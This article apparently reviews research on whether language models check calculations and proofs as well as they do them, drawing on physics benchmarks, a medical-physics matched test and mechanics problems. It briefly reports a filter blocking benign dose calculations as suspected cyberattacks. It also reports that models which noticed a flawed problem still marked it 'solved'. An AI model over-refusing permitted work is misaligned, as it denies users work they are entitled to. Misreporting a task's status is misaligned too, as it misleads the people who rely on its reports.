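In one grader error, the model got no marks for giving the tension in a rope as *P*/(3√6), which equals the reference answer, √6*P*/18. In one benchmark error, the reference answer was −√2 for a ratio of the form (1 − cos *a*)/(1 − cos *b*). Neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative, so −√2 is impossible. The model's answer, 2 − √2, was correct.

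Another question was how long an electron took to reach a detector, but it gave no distance or speed. The answer key listed 33 nanoseconds. GPT-5.6 Sol replied that the information was insufficient, so in this case at least, a model identified an unanswerable question that the people who prepared the benchmark had missed.

The next table shows the experts' verdicts and GPT-5.6 Sol's average score, in per cent, before and after the corrections. For the first four benchmarks, the experts reviewed only questions where the model's answers had been marked wrong, and removed the faulty ones. For the last two, they also reviewed questions the model had got right, and repaired faulty ones where they could.

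| Benchmark | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5 | 90.2 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0 | 94.6 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0 | 92.1 |
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3 | 78.7 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 | 61.0 | 87.2 |
| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 | 32.3 | 87.5 |

In the first four benchmarks, the model was at fault in only 12 of 250 apparent errors. That number is somewhat uncertain, because two physicists reviewed 196 of the cases and disagreed in 22 about whether the model was to blame. A third review settled those 22. Even if the model had been at fault in all of them, it would have been responsible for at most 34 of the 250.

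The scores before and after correction aren't directly comparable, because the questions changed. On HLE-Physics, the score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% because the experts removed 86 of the 202 questions. The number of correct answers fell slightly, from about 96 to about 91. The experts had found those 86 among the questions the model failed, so any faulty question it had passed stayed in. On PHYBench, the number of correct answers did rise, from about 27 to 79, mainly because the new marking accepted equivalent formulas.

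The jump on CritPt needs particular care. The 32.3% score comes from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, and covers 70 problems. Ansari and colleagues had no access to the official answers, so their experts worked out their own for 56 of the problems, with one expert assigned to each. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on those 56 before anyone repaired the wording, so most of the increase depends on the new answers and marking, which nobody could compare with the official ones. Some independent support comes from Anthropic, which had experts correct 31 of the problem statements. Claude Fable 5.1 then scored 88.4% on Anthropic's version.

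Ansari and colleagues conclude that the leading physics benchmarks are nearly saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for the tests to measure much further progress. This is convincing for the exercises in the first three benchmarks, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90% without tools. It is less convincing for HLE-Physics, where the same model failed about a fifth of the time even with tools. The conclusion also does not apply to every frontier model, since Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no tools, scored only 54.6% on the corrected CritPt.

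High scores on questions with known answers are also weak evidence that a model can do research. Ansari and colleagues tried GPT-based agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents didn't fully solve any of them.

### Errors that software leaves in place

After the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 45 of the physics questions correctly at most once in four attempts. In one of these, it correctly found three numbers, 48, 16 and 128. The question asked for their sum, 192, but all four attempts added the reciprocals, 1/48 + 1/16 + 1/128. Using a program for the arithmetic would not have prevented this mistake, because the model chose the wrong numbers to add.

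Some of the model's other errors came from overlooking a special case that the question allowed, or from using a valid result where it didn't apply. In a problem about an exploding projectile, the model applied a rule about the fragments' centre of mass to the places where they landed. The rule describes all the fragments at the same moment, but they can land at different times. The model had tools for this question, but they didn't help because it had chosen the wrong equation.

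Medical calculations make these stages easier to separate, since the solver has to pick a formula, find the inputs in a patient's notes, convert the units and do the arithmetic. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) classifies errors by similar stages. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) reports that giving a model the formula nearly eliminated errors in recalling it. With the best prompt, GLM-4.6V still got 18% of the answers wrong, mostly because it took the wrong values from the notes or calculated imprecisely.

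A calculator can fix imprecise arithmetic but not wrong values. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) describes how tools substantially reduce numerical errors, though a badly chosen formula or faulty code can still produce a wrong answer. The system it proposes therefore records the rule, the inputs and the program's output, so that someone can see where an error began.

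Body mass index, for example, is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. For someone who weighs 70 kg and is 175 cm tall, it is 70/1.75², or about 22.9. If a model enters the height as 175, the program will do the division correctly and return about 0.0023, an absurd result, without an error message. A line of code that rejects impossible values could catch the mistake, but the model has to include that line and set a suitable range.

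The same limit applies to the modelling contest, where Liu and colleagues found that models rarely went back to correct mistakes from earlier stages. Even if those models could have run their programs, they would still have had to recognise when a program ran without errors but solved the wrong problem.

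## The same calculation done and then checked by the same model

Software can't catch every mistake, so an obvious safeguard is to have a model check the finished calculation. How much this helps depends partly on whether models are better at checking calculations than at doing them. Comparing scores from separate benchmarks can't settle this, because the problems differ too. A model that gets 99% of long sums right but catches 40% of flawed proofs may do so because sums are easier for it than proofs. Even AdvancedMathBench, which tested both proving and checking, mostly used different problems for the two.

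In a matched test, the model solves a problem in one conversation and judges someone else's answer to the same problem in another. Suppose that answer is wrong. If the model solves the problem correctly but accepts the wrong answer, it has failed to use information it evidently had. If it makes the same mistake in both conversations, it probably has a misconception, and asking it to check for that mistake won't help. If it can't solve the problem but still catches the error, checking was easier for it than calculating.

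Even in a matched test, the solving and checking scores aren't directly comparable, because a guess at "correct or incorrect" is right about half the time, while a guessed calculation is almost never right. Pandit and colleagues had three models check their own solutions step by step. The models usually judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had solved correctly, which Pandit and colleagues take as a hopeful sign that checking is easier. But a checker with no skill could match the solving score exactly by accepting every step.

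Marking can also distort the comparison. In *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026) had GPT-4 and GPT-5 solve 800 problems and find the first wrong step, if any, in a given solution to each. On the harder half, GPT-5 correctly judged the given solution for 70.5% of the problems it had solved and 24.6% of those it hadn't.

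This may be weaker evidence that solving helps with checking than it seems, because the models' step numbers probably didn't match those in the answer key, which counted from 0. In one example, GPT-4 described exactly the mistake that the human annotators had marked, but called it step 3 instead of step 2 and got no credit. Such miscounting would explain why neither model located more than 10% of the errors. If nearly every flawed solution counts as a failed check, the checking score mostly measures how many of the given solutions were correct. Correct solutions are more common for easy problems, which the model is also more likely to solve.

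### A matched test in medical physics

*MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) uses a more careful matched test, built from calculations that hospital physicists do. Some convert a prescribed radiotherapy dose into monitor units, the machine setting for how much radiation to deliver. Others calibrate the beam, determine how thick a treatment room's walls must be, or estimate the dose from a scan or a radioactive drug. One calibration error can affect every patient treated with that beam, so physicists routinely check each other's work.

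Ten programs generate the problems. Each one draws realistic numbers for a case and computes the reference answer from published formulas. Five of them turn the same numbers into three tasks:

- Calculation: the model receives the data and works out the answer.
- Worksheet check: the model receives the data and a colleague's numbered working. It decides whether the working is correct and names the first wrong step.
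- Result check: the model receives the data and only the colleague's final number.

The other five programs produce only calculations. In half of the checks, the worksheet contains one planted error, such as a missing factor, a wrong formula, a unit mistake or two swapped digits. The later steps follow from the error, as they would in a real worksheet. A calculation counts as correct if it differs from the reference answer by no more than a set tolerance, which ranges from 0.5% to 2% depending on the type of calculation.

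In October 2026, twelve models worked through 600 calculations, 300 worksheet checks and 300 result checks, with one attempt at each and no tools. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were given only half of the items to save money. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Calculations correct | Worksheet errors caught | Correct worksheets rejected | Wrong results caught | Correct results rejected |
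|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0 | 100 | 1 | 97 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.7 | 99 | 0 | 97 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 99.5 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3 | 99 | 1 | 99 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 93.7 | 99 | 2 | 99 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 93.5 | 90 | 3 | 95 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.0 | 100 | 0 | 97 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.0 | 95 | 42 | 92 | 36 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.7 | 83 | 5 | 97 | 25 |
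| Mistral Large 3 | 84.8 | 96 | 67 | 90 | 85 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 76.5 | 82 | 5 | 96 | 39 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.3 | 69 | 61 | 95 | 71 |

The first four models calculated almost without error. Of their nine answers marked wrong, only five contained real mistakes. Three of these were misplaced decimal points that made a dose ten times too large or too small. The four answers without real mistakes followed the official report on radiation shielding where the test had misstated the report's rule or left a factor unspecified.

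Claude Fable 5.1 calculates better than its 90% score indicates. The provider's filter blocked 15 of its 300 calculations as suspected cyberattack material, and another 11 replies stopped almost at once. It got 98.5% of the rest right.

Five models, the top four and Claude Fable 5.1, caught at least 96.7% of the planted errors in both kinds of check and rejected at most 4% of the correct work. They did this well partly because most of the errors were large. About 85% of the errors changed the final result by at least 5%, and more than half by over 20%. A rule that flags unusual results without doing any calculation would have caught 37% of the errors and rejected 5% of the correct results. There was also only one error per problem, and no errors in the input data, such as a miscopied field size.

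Some of the missed errors were due to flaws in the test. In seven result checks, the planted error changed which quantity the colleague had reported, for example giving the monitor units for a whole course of treatment instead of a single session. The prompt didn't say which quantity was wanted, so the number was a correct answer to a different question. Excluding those seven checks, each of the five models caught at least 99.3% of the wrong results.

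As with proofs, models that calculate about equally well can differ greatly at checking. Mistral Large 3 and gpt-oss-120b got almost the same share of calculations right, but Mistral Large 3 rejected two-thirds of the correct worksheets, while gpt-oss-120b rejected only one in twenty.

### What seeing the working changed

The five best checkers did about equally well with and without the colleague's working. Six of the other seven rejected more correct answers when they saw only the result. The increase was largest for gpt-oss-20b, from 5% to 39%.

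A natural way to check a bare result is to redo the calculation and compare. Nusrat estimated how often this would go wrong by comparing each colleague's result with the model's own answer to the matching calculation. Recalculation would have led Claude Sonnet 5.5 to reject 13.3% of the correct results, and it actually rejected 10.7%. The prediction was about as close for four of the other weaker models, so recalculation could account for most of their false alarms. It can't account for most of Mistral Large 3's false alarms, because that model rejected 85% of the correct results and recalculation would have led it to reject only 19%.

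Such a false alarm can introduce an error as well as waste time. When Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and gpt-oss-120b rejected a correct result, the value they proposed instead was wrong every time.

On the matched problems, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rejected 3% of the correct results when it had solved the matching calculation and 60% when it hadn't. This gap may come from the type of calculation rather than the particular numbers, because some types were hard for the model throughout, which would raise both its calculation errors and its rejections of correct results. Comparing problems of the same type and level could help separate these explanations, but the model usually got either all of those calculations right or all of them wrong, so few such comparisons were possible.

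Seeing the working also made missing factors easier to overlook. GPT-6 Luna caught all 44 missing factors when it saw only the result, but 33 when it saw the worksheet. The two gpt-oss models and Gemma 3 27B showed the same pattern. When a worksheet leaves out a factor, every line can still be arithmetically correct, so a reader who checks line by line finds nothing wrong, while one who recalculates from scratch gets a different number.

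Models also have trouble spotting omissions in other kinds of reasoning. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested how stable models' verdicts were when they acted as checkers, and found that they identified contradictions in 100% of calls but omissions in only 28.4%.

### The missing inverse-square correction

Some models included the factor for distance in their own calculations but failed to detect when a colleague had left it out. Radiation from a small source spreads out as it travels, so its intensity falls with the square of the distance and is a quarter as strong at twice the distance.

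In one of the published problems, a patient needs 54 gray (the unit of absorbed dose) over 30 sessions, or 180 centigray per session. The machine's output was measured 101.5 cm from the source, but the tumour is at 100 cm, where the beam is slightly stronger. Correcting for this means multiplying the dose per monitor unit by (101.5/100)², or about 1.030.

The colleague's worksheet leaves out this correction. It applies the factors for field size, depth, wedge and tray, and gets 0.5678 centigray per monitor unit. Dividing 180 by 0.5678 gives 317.0 monitor units. With the correction, the dose per unit is about 0.5850 centigray and the right setting is 307.7. The patient would receive 3% too much radiation in every session. At higher beam energies, the excess can reach 6.5%.

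This error appeared in only one result check in the main test, and four of the ten models given that check missed it. Nusrat therefore generated 20 new cases of the same calculation and gave them to six of the models. For each case, the models had to do the calculation and also check four answers: a worksheet and a bare result that each left out the correction, and a correct worksheet and a correct result. The table shows counts out of 20.

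| Model | Own calculation correct | Faulty worksheets caught | Wrong results caught | Correct worksheets rejected | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 14 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 17 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 | 2 | 12 | 4 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 19 |

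GPT-6 Luna got 17 of the 20 calculations right but accepted 16 of the 20 faulty worksheets. In at least 13 cases, therefore, it applied the correction in its own calculation but approved working that left it out. When it saw only the wrong results, without the working, it accepted 11 of the 20.

Claude Opus 5.5 had trouble only with bare results. It accepted 6 wrong ones and rejected 6 correct ones, and in 5 of those rejections it proposed the value without the correction. It therefore seems to have omitted the correction in about 11 of its 40 result checks. It omitted the correction in only 1 of its own 40 calculations, counting the 20 similar problems in the main test. The model apparently calculated less carefully when asked to check a number than when asked to find one. Both of these models did this calculation better than they checked it.

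Claude Sonnet 5.5 failed for a different reason. It left the correction out of all 20 of its own calculations, accepted all 20 wrong results and rejected 19 of the 20 correct ones. In some replies, it said that this type of treatment needs no correction. That is true when the machine's output is measured at the treatment point, but according to the problem, this machine's output was not measured there. More reasoning effort helped only a little. On the 20 similar problems in the main test, the model omitted the correction 19 times at the default setting and 14 times at high effort.

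A second calculation by the same model is therefore a poor check when the model has a misconception. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found the same difficulty with medical images. It took questions that a model had answered wrongly and asked them again with the first answer hidden. About three-quarters of the new answers repeated the original error or were compatible with it, and few were correct.

The six-model test shows that a model can do a calculation correctly and then accept a wrong answer to it, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. Nusrat designed the test after seeing the main results, chose three of the models based on how accurately they had done this calculation, and tested only one kind of mistake. Each model answered each item once. The faulty worksheets each had ten steps, while a correct one has eleven, which if anything should have made the mistake easier to spot.

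The reference answers also need outside confirmation. With the help of an AI assistant, Nusrat wrote both the generators and a second program to check them, working from the same specification. The two programs agree almost perfectly, but a mistake in the specification would affect both, as happened with the shielding rule. No physicist outside the project has yet reviewed the answers or taken the test.

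### When checking goes better than solving

A matched test in engineering produced the opposite result for one of the same models. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested gpt-oss-120b on 52 standard mechanics problems, on topics such as buckling columns and spinning disks, and the model solved only 11. It then read 42 worked solutions from the same problem generators, of which 21 were correct and 21 each had one planted wrong step. It caught 20 of the 21 errors, correctly identified the wrong step in 19, and did not flag any of the correct solutions.

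Guessing can't explain that score. However, the solutions came from separate draws, so the model wasn't checking the same problems it had failed to solve. Solving was also the stricter task, because every number in the answer had to be within 1% of the reference. A model can detect an error in a given formula without being able to complete a long calculation to that accuracy.

Whether a model is better at checking or calculating may depend partly on the difficulty of the problem. In *Exposing the Achilles' Heel* (2025), Singh, Nambi and Vineet gave models word problems with worked solutions and asked them to judge each solution and then give the right answer. On easy school problems, GPT-4o gave the right answer 98% of the time but scored only 0.85 out of 1 for detecting mistakes. On hard entrance-exam problems, it gave the right answer only 38% of the time but still scored 0.79 for detection.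 The two scores measure different things, and the model could use the given solution to work out its answer, so only the reversal between easy and hard problems is informative.

Models can struggle to find where an argument goes wrong even when they have solved the problem themselves. *PRISM-Bench* (2025) used visual puzzles, each with reasoning that contained an error. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to locate the first error in 41% of the puzzles it had solved, and the six weakest models failed in more than 70%. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) tested whether models could find an input on which a subtly wrong program fails. This was sometimes harder for them than writing a correct program.

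### Noticing that the problem itself is wrong

People don't always ask for a check, so it also matters whether a model detects a fault in a problem while solving it. Yang and Wang tested this with 30 pairs of harder mechanics problems. In each pair, one version was sound and the other had a single changed value or assumption that made it impossible. The model could report "solved" or "cannot solve", and Yang and Wang didn't warn it that a problem might be flawed.

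In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. The loads lift the beam's left end by 3.49 mm. In the flawed version, a gauge shows this end moving down by 2.84 mm, which contradicts the rest of the data. Claude Sonnet 5 treated the reading as confirmation that the end had stayed in contact with the bed.

Claude Opus 4.8 solved 25 of the 30 sound problems but rejected only 5 of the 25 matching flawed ones. Of all 30 flawed problems, GPT-5.5 rejected 28 and Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 7. GPT-5.5 was no better at solving problems, however. On a separate set of 25 sound problems, it solved 16 and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19.

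A model can notice the flaw in a problem and still fail to reject it. Three newer models, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5, failed to reject a flawed problem 12 times between them, and all 12 replies mentioned the flaw. In 11 of them, the model solved a corrected version and reported the original as "solved". An engineer reading the reply would see the warning, but a program that read only the status would miss it.

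In a later test, Yang and Wang changed the answer form, replacing "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking for the type of defect and a reason. Claude Opus 4.8 then rejected all 30 flawed problems, compared with 9 in a run with the old form at about the same time. But it solved only 19 of the sound problems, down from 24. A change that improves checking can therefore make solving worse.

Rejection was also less stable than solving. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the flawed problems in its first three runs. About a day later, with the same prompts, it rejected 12. Yang and Wang couldn't tell whether the provider had changed the model or whether its behaviour varies that much. The number of sound problems it solved only fell from 29 to 28.

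## Why checking and doing come apart

Some models approve calculations they would have done differently themselves, and others catch errors in problems they can't solve. The possible explanations involve logic, the network's design and its training. They lead to different predictions, which the test results can support or contradict.

### One flaw is enough to refute a proof

A proof is sound only if every step holds, so someone refuting it can stop at the first real flaw, while someone vouching for it has to check every step without missing an error.

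A checker that never flags a sound step and catches each wrong one 90% of the time would pass a proof with three mistakes only about once in a thousand times, because catching any one of them is enough to reject the proof. If it checked 1,000 proofs, of which 900 contained a single mistake and the rest none, it would reject 810, all of them flawed. It would approve the other 190, including 90 flawed ones.

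A checker's rejections are less trustworthy if it sometimes raises false objections, because one false objection is enough to reject a proof, just as one real flaw is. With a 1% chance of a false objection at each step, the checker would reject about a third of all sound 40-step proofs. A rejection therefore shows that a proof is wrong only if the flaw is confirmed.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models learn to confirm an alleged flaw in a proof more easily than to find one, and they use this to label proofs automatically. A model analyses each proof many times, and further passes examine only the flaws it has alleged. If no pass finds a valid flaw, they label the proof correct, although nothing has positively confirmed that it is.

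A single counterexample is enough to refute a claim, but it can be hard to find. In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, models had to find an input on which a wrong program fails, and ordinary software could test any suggestion immediately. OpenAI's o3-mini succeeded for fewer than 9% of 324 programs, although its competition rating implied that it could solve nearly half of the problems itself. Showing it a correct program raised its score only to 9.3%. The test dates from February 2025 and left out programs that random inputs could easily break.

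Strong proof checkers also seem to differ from weak ones mainly in how well they find flaws. On the three collections in *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions*, all the models accepted a similar share of correct proofs but differed greatly in how many flawed ones they caught. The AdvancedMathBench results fit this pattern less well, because false-alarm rates ranged from under 4% to 33%.

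Open conjectures offer another test, since one counterexample can refute a conjecture but a proof has to cover every case. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) drew 200 conjectures at random from recent papers and gave them to GPT-5.6 Sol. They then ran a more powerful version of the model on the unresolved conjectures, and GPT-6 Astra Pro on those that still remained.

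| Attempt | Counterexamples proposed | Proofs proposed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 15 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 6 | 11 |

Counterexamples were more common than proofs at first, and many were easy to find. About 60% of the counterexamples that came from the first two attempts and passed a review were standard objects that a specialist would try early on. Some worked only because a conjecture was loosely worded, as when it failed for the group with one element. Once the easy refutations were gone, proofs outnumbered counterexamples.

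We would expect this pattern if easy refutations come first, but nobody knows how many of the 200 conjectures are false. If most are false, counterexamples would be more common than proofs even if they were no easier to find. Another instance of the same model reviewed each solution and passed 84%, but no experts checked the solutions.

There is also an argument that checking should be easier in both directions. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a solution as a chain of deductions from the premises to the conclusion. The solver has to find the chain, while the checker only has to test its links. The argument works well for proofs in Lean, where every link is explicit and an ordinary program can test it.

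A proof in ordinary language leaves out steps that the reader should be able to supply. To verify a claim that a bound "clearly" holds, a checker must decide whether a short argument for it exists, which is itself a small proving problem. This may be why unjustified leaps were the most common flaw that GPT-5.5 missed on AdvancedMathBench.

### The generation-verification gap

Researchers often express the difference between checking and doing as a generation-verification gap. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define it by what happens when one model filters another's answers:

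gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f* filtered by *g*) − *J*(*f*)

Here *f* is the model that produces the answers, *g* is the model that checks them, and *J* is the average quality of the answers, such as the share that are correct. *f* and *g* can be the same model. In the general definition, the checker can weight answers instead of only keeping or discarding them.

For a single problem, the gap follows from the detection rate *D* and the false-alarm rate *F*, applied here to answers instead of proofs. If a share *a* of the answers is correct, the share that is correct after filtering is:

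*a*(1 − *F*) / [*a*(1 − *F*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *D*)]

When some answers are right and some are wrong, discarding the ones a checker rejects raises accuracy exactly when the checker rejects a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. Suppose 60% of the answers are right, and the checker rejects 50% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. After filtering, 73% are right, so the gap between filtered and unfiltered accuracy is 13 points, even though the checker misses half of the errors. A positive gap therefore means that checking adds some information, not that the model checks better than it solves.

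*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses a simpler definition, in which the gap is positive if choosing one answer from several attempts gives better accuracy than a single attempt. Under this definition, a majority vote can produce a positive gap even though it doesn't check the reasoning.

In an extreme case, a model can judge solutions without being able to produce any. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), a model with about a billion parameters learned to judge accurately whether a route was a Hamiltonian cycle, which is a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. However, it could not generate a single valid cycle.

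The gap can also disappear in small models. Song and colleagues measured it in Qwen, Llama and Yi models from 2024 or earlier, and on school mathematics the smallest models had no gap, or a negative one, with nearly every method of checking. On small sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the largest Qwen-2 model from 9% to 26% but did nothing for the smaller Qwen-2 models. Although checking a sudoku grid is simple in principle, filtering helps only if the model can do it.

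The gap between checking and solving depends on both the checker and the solver. It grew when Song and colleagues used a stronger checker and shrank when they used a stronger solver, whose remaining errors were harder to spot. A better solver can therefore make a checker look worse, even if the checker hasn't changed.

On trivia questions, the gap was less than one point for every Qwen-2 model, perhaps because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. But in *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) did find a gap for facts when they trained eight open models on invented ones, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it, and the gap usually closed with more training. When the models then trained on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce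 the answers faster than the ability to recognise them.

Real facts showed a similar pattern. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. When asked whether a given score was right, it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones, an average of 84%. Guessing explains part of the difference, because a yes-or-no guess is right half the time. But a model that guessed whenever it didn't know the score would still need to know 68% of the scores to reach 84%, which is more than the 50% GPT-5.4 could give. Raising the reasoning effort did not close this gap.

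The two studies may disagree because their wrong answers came from different sources. Song and colleagues had models check their own answers, so the models had already found the wrong ones plausible enough to give, whereas Davidson and colleagues supplied wrong answers from outside. A model may easily reject a mistake from another source and still accept its own. Claude Sonnet 5.5 accepted its own mistake when it left the same correction out of both its calculations and its checks.

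Davidson and colleagues also replaced some of the invented facts with new ones. The models then gave the new answer when asked, but accepted both the old and new answers when checking. Models may have a similar problem with published theorems that were later corrected, though this experiment didn't test that.

Models are sometimes worse at checking than at doing. GPT-6 Luna, for example, applied a correction in its own calculations but approved worksheets that left it out. For proofs in ordinary language, Shao and colleagues say that models had no advantage in checking over writing to build on. When asked to write a proof and assess it in the same answer, a model tended to call the proof correct even when a separate checker easily found flaws.

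### What the architecture limits

The models discussed here are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers. A model can therefore perform only a fixed number of consecutive operations before it chooses the next token, however hard the question is.

A chain of thought relaxes this limit, because the model can write down an intermediate result and use it in later steps. To multiply 23 by 17, it can write 23 × 10 = 230 and 23 × 7 = 161, then add them to get 391. Without written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved in 2024 that with *T* written steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit with *T* components can.

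This predicts that a model will do badly on long calculations when it writes only the answer, and better when it shows its working. The addition results mostly fit this prediction, although gpt-oss-120b still failed half of its 100-digit sums with written reasoning. The theorem establishes only what some transformer could do, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular model has learned to do it.

Zhang (2025) goes much further in *Comprehension Without Competence*, arguing that these networks can't calculate reliably at all. The starting point is a failure by Claude Sonnet 4, which explained correctly how to compare two decimals and then said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Zhang gives three reasons for such failures:

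- The model represents "9.11" in a way that mixes its uses as a number, a date and a software version.
- The parts of the network that have to produce the result can't multiply exactly, so they store patterns instead.
- Training to predict text doesn't connect the description of a method with carrying it out.

The claim of impossibility depends on the second reason. The network components Zhang analyses compute functions made of flat pieces, and no such function equals *x* × *y* everywhere. But a model can multiply without one that does. If it works digit by digit, there are only 100 possible pairs of digits, and it only has to give the right token the highest score. Mohsenvand's Sketchpad, a small transformer, already does this kind of step without error.

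Standard results in circuit complexity show that multiplication is in TC⁰, though Zhang says it isn't. Determinants probably are outside TC⁰, which fits many models' poor results on them in *LinAlg-Bench*. But circuit complexity describes what happens as problems grow without limit, so it can't explain a failure on a 5-by-5 matrix.

If "impossible" refers to models in general, it is wrong, because the best models in Mohsenvand's October 2026 test calculated products of up to 20 digits without error. But those models could write out reasoning steps, and Zhang's analysis formally excludes models with tools or written reasoning steps. This leaves the much narrower claim that a transformer can't do arbitrarily long calculations in one go.

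The failure Zhang set out to explain is real, though. A model can describe a method and still not follow it, as the puzzle experiments also found. Zhang compared how an older model, LLaMA2-7B, represents instructions, equations and worded results internally, and found that the instructions formed separate clusters. This is weak evidence of separate mechanisms for explaining and doing, because the clusters could also reflect the different words used in instructions and equations.

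*Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Liao, 2026) presents a theorem about how a model's "decision advantage" changes over long reasoning. This advantage is the probability that the model gives the right conclusion minus the probability that it gives the wrong one. If every step preserves at most a fraction *η* of the advantage, it shrinks exponentially. With *η* = 0.99, an advantage of 0.9 falls below 0.1 within about 219 steps.

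Liao assumes this steady loss rather than deriving it from how transformers work. The theorem also excludes backtracking and any means of restoring lost information, but a reasoning model can backtrack and reread what it has written. GPT-6.1 Sol got 19 of 20 sums of 1,000-digit numbers right, so if the theorem applied, each column would have to preserve roughly 99.99% of the advantage or more. The advice to split long work into short segments has some support, since giving models one puzzle move at a time usually helped.

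None of these limits explains why a model would calculate well but check badly. A checker has the whole argument in front of it and can examine many steps at once, so a limit on consecutive operations should hurt solving more. This is consistent with the results for gpt-oss-120b, which caught errors in mechanics problems it mostly couldn't solve. But such a limit doesn't explain why reasoning models with plenty of room to write out their reasoning still approve flawed proofs.

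### How models do arithmetic internally

In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues studied what happens inside language models when they do arithmetic. Zhang reports that they found the models using a "bag of heuristics", many partial rules spread over several layers, rather than a single procedure for adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing.

For 47 + 36, one such rule might favour numbers near 80, and another might favour numbers ending in 3. Neither rule is enough to find the answer alone, but 83 satisfies both.

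In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models they studied represent a number partly by its positions on several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The position on the period-2 circle shows whether the number is odd or even, and the position on the period-10 circle gives its last digit. To add two numbers, a model combines their positions, much as one adds hours on a clock face.

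If a model combines several partial signals, its errors should have a pattern, because one signal can be right while another is wrong. Qwen3.5-2B's multiplication errors look like this. Its answers were roughly the right size, and when the tens digit was wrong, it was nearly always off by an even number. But nobody has traced those errors to such signals, and Kantamneni and Tegmark studied addition in other models.

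Partial signals would also make a poor check. If a model answers 93 to 47 + 36, the last digit is right and the size is roughly right, so the same signals that led to the mistake could also lead the model to accept it.

Zhang found that the internal state of LLaMA2-7B moved gradually towards its final form from layer to layer, and interprets this as the assembly of stored patterns. But an exact procedure spread over many layers could produce the same gradual change, so the measurements don't settle how models calculate.

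All of this work concerns older models, most with about 6 to 8 billion parameters, that answered without writing out intermediate steps. It doesn't show how a frontier model gets a 20-digit product right. A frontier model can write out its steps, so each one may need only short operations that even a bag of heuristics could do exactly.

### What training rewards

Much of language models' recent progress in mathematics comes from reinforcement learning on questions with short answers. A program compares the model's answer with the reference answer and rewards a match. Shao and colleagues credit this method with raising models' scores on competitions such as AIME from poor to near-perfect within a year.

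The same reward gives little guidance about proofs. A model can reach the right number through bad reasoning, and many proofs don't end in a number. *ProofVerifier* (2026) points out that the reward for a proof has to depend on the whole argument. That requires a reliable judge, which developers lack. PRM800K, a widely used collection, needed about 800,000 human labels for the steps of ordinary solutions.

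If this explanation is right, training a model to solve problems should improve its checking only slightly, while training it to check should help. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on different tasks for the same number of updates.

They obtained their labels without human annotators. A Claude model wrote each proof as a series of sentences and paired every sentence with a step in Lean. Lean then checked the steps, and another model call tried to separate mathematical errors from faults in the Lean code. This produced 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps. The trained checker received only the sentences as input.

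The table shows percentage scores on four tests of checking. The LeanPRM-Bench score is the percentage of proofs in which the model labelled every step correctly. Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench use balanced accuracy, and ProcessBench uses a version of balanced F1.

| Model | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before this training | 48.2 | 37.1 | 53.8 | 74.3 |
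| Trained to solve problems | 48.3 | 33.6 | 52.4 | 71.2 |
| Trained to check, human labels | 60.3 | 63.1 | 57.0 | 83.0 |
| Trained to check, Lean labels | 74.7 | 72.8 | 66.4 | 74.9 |
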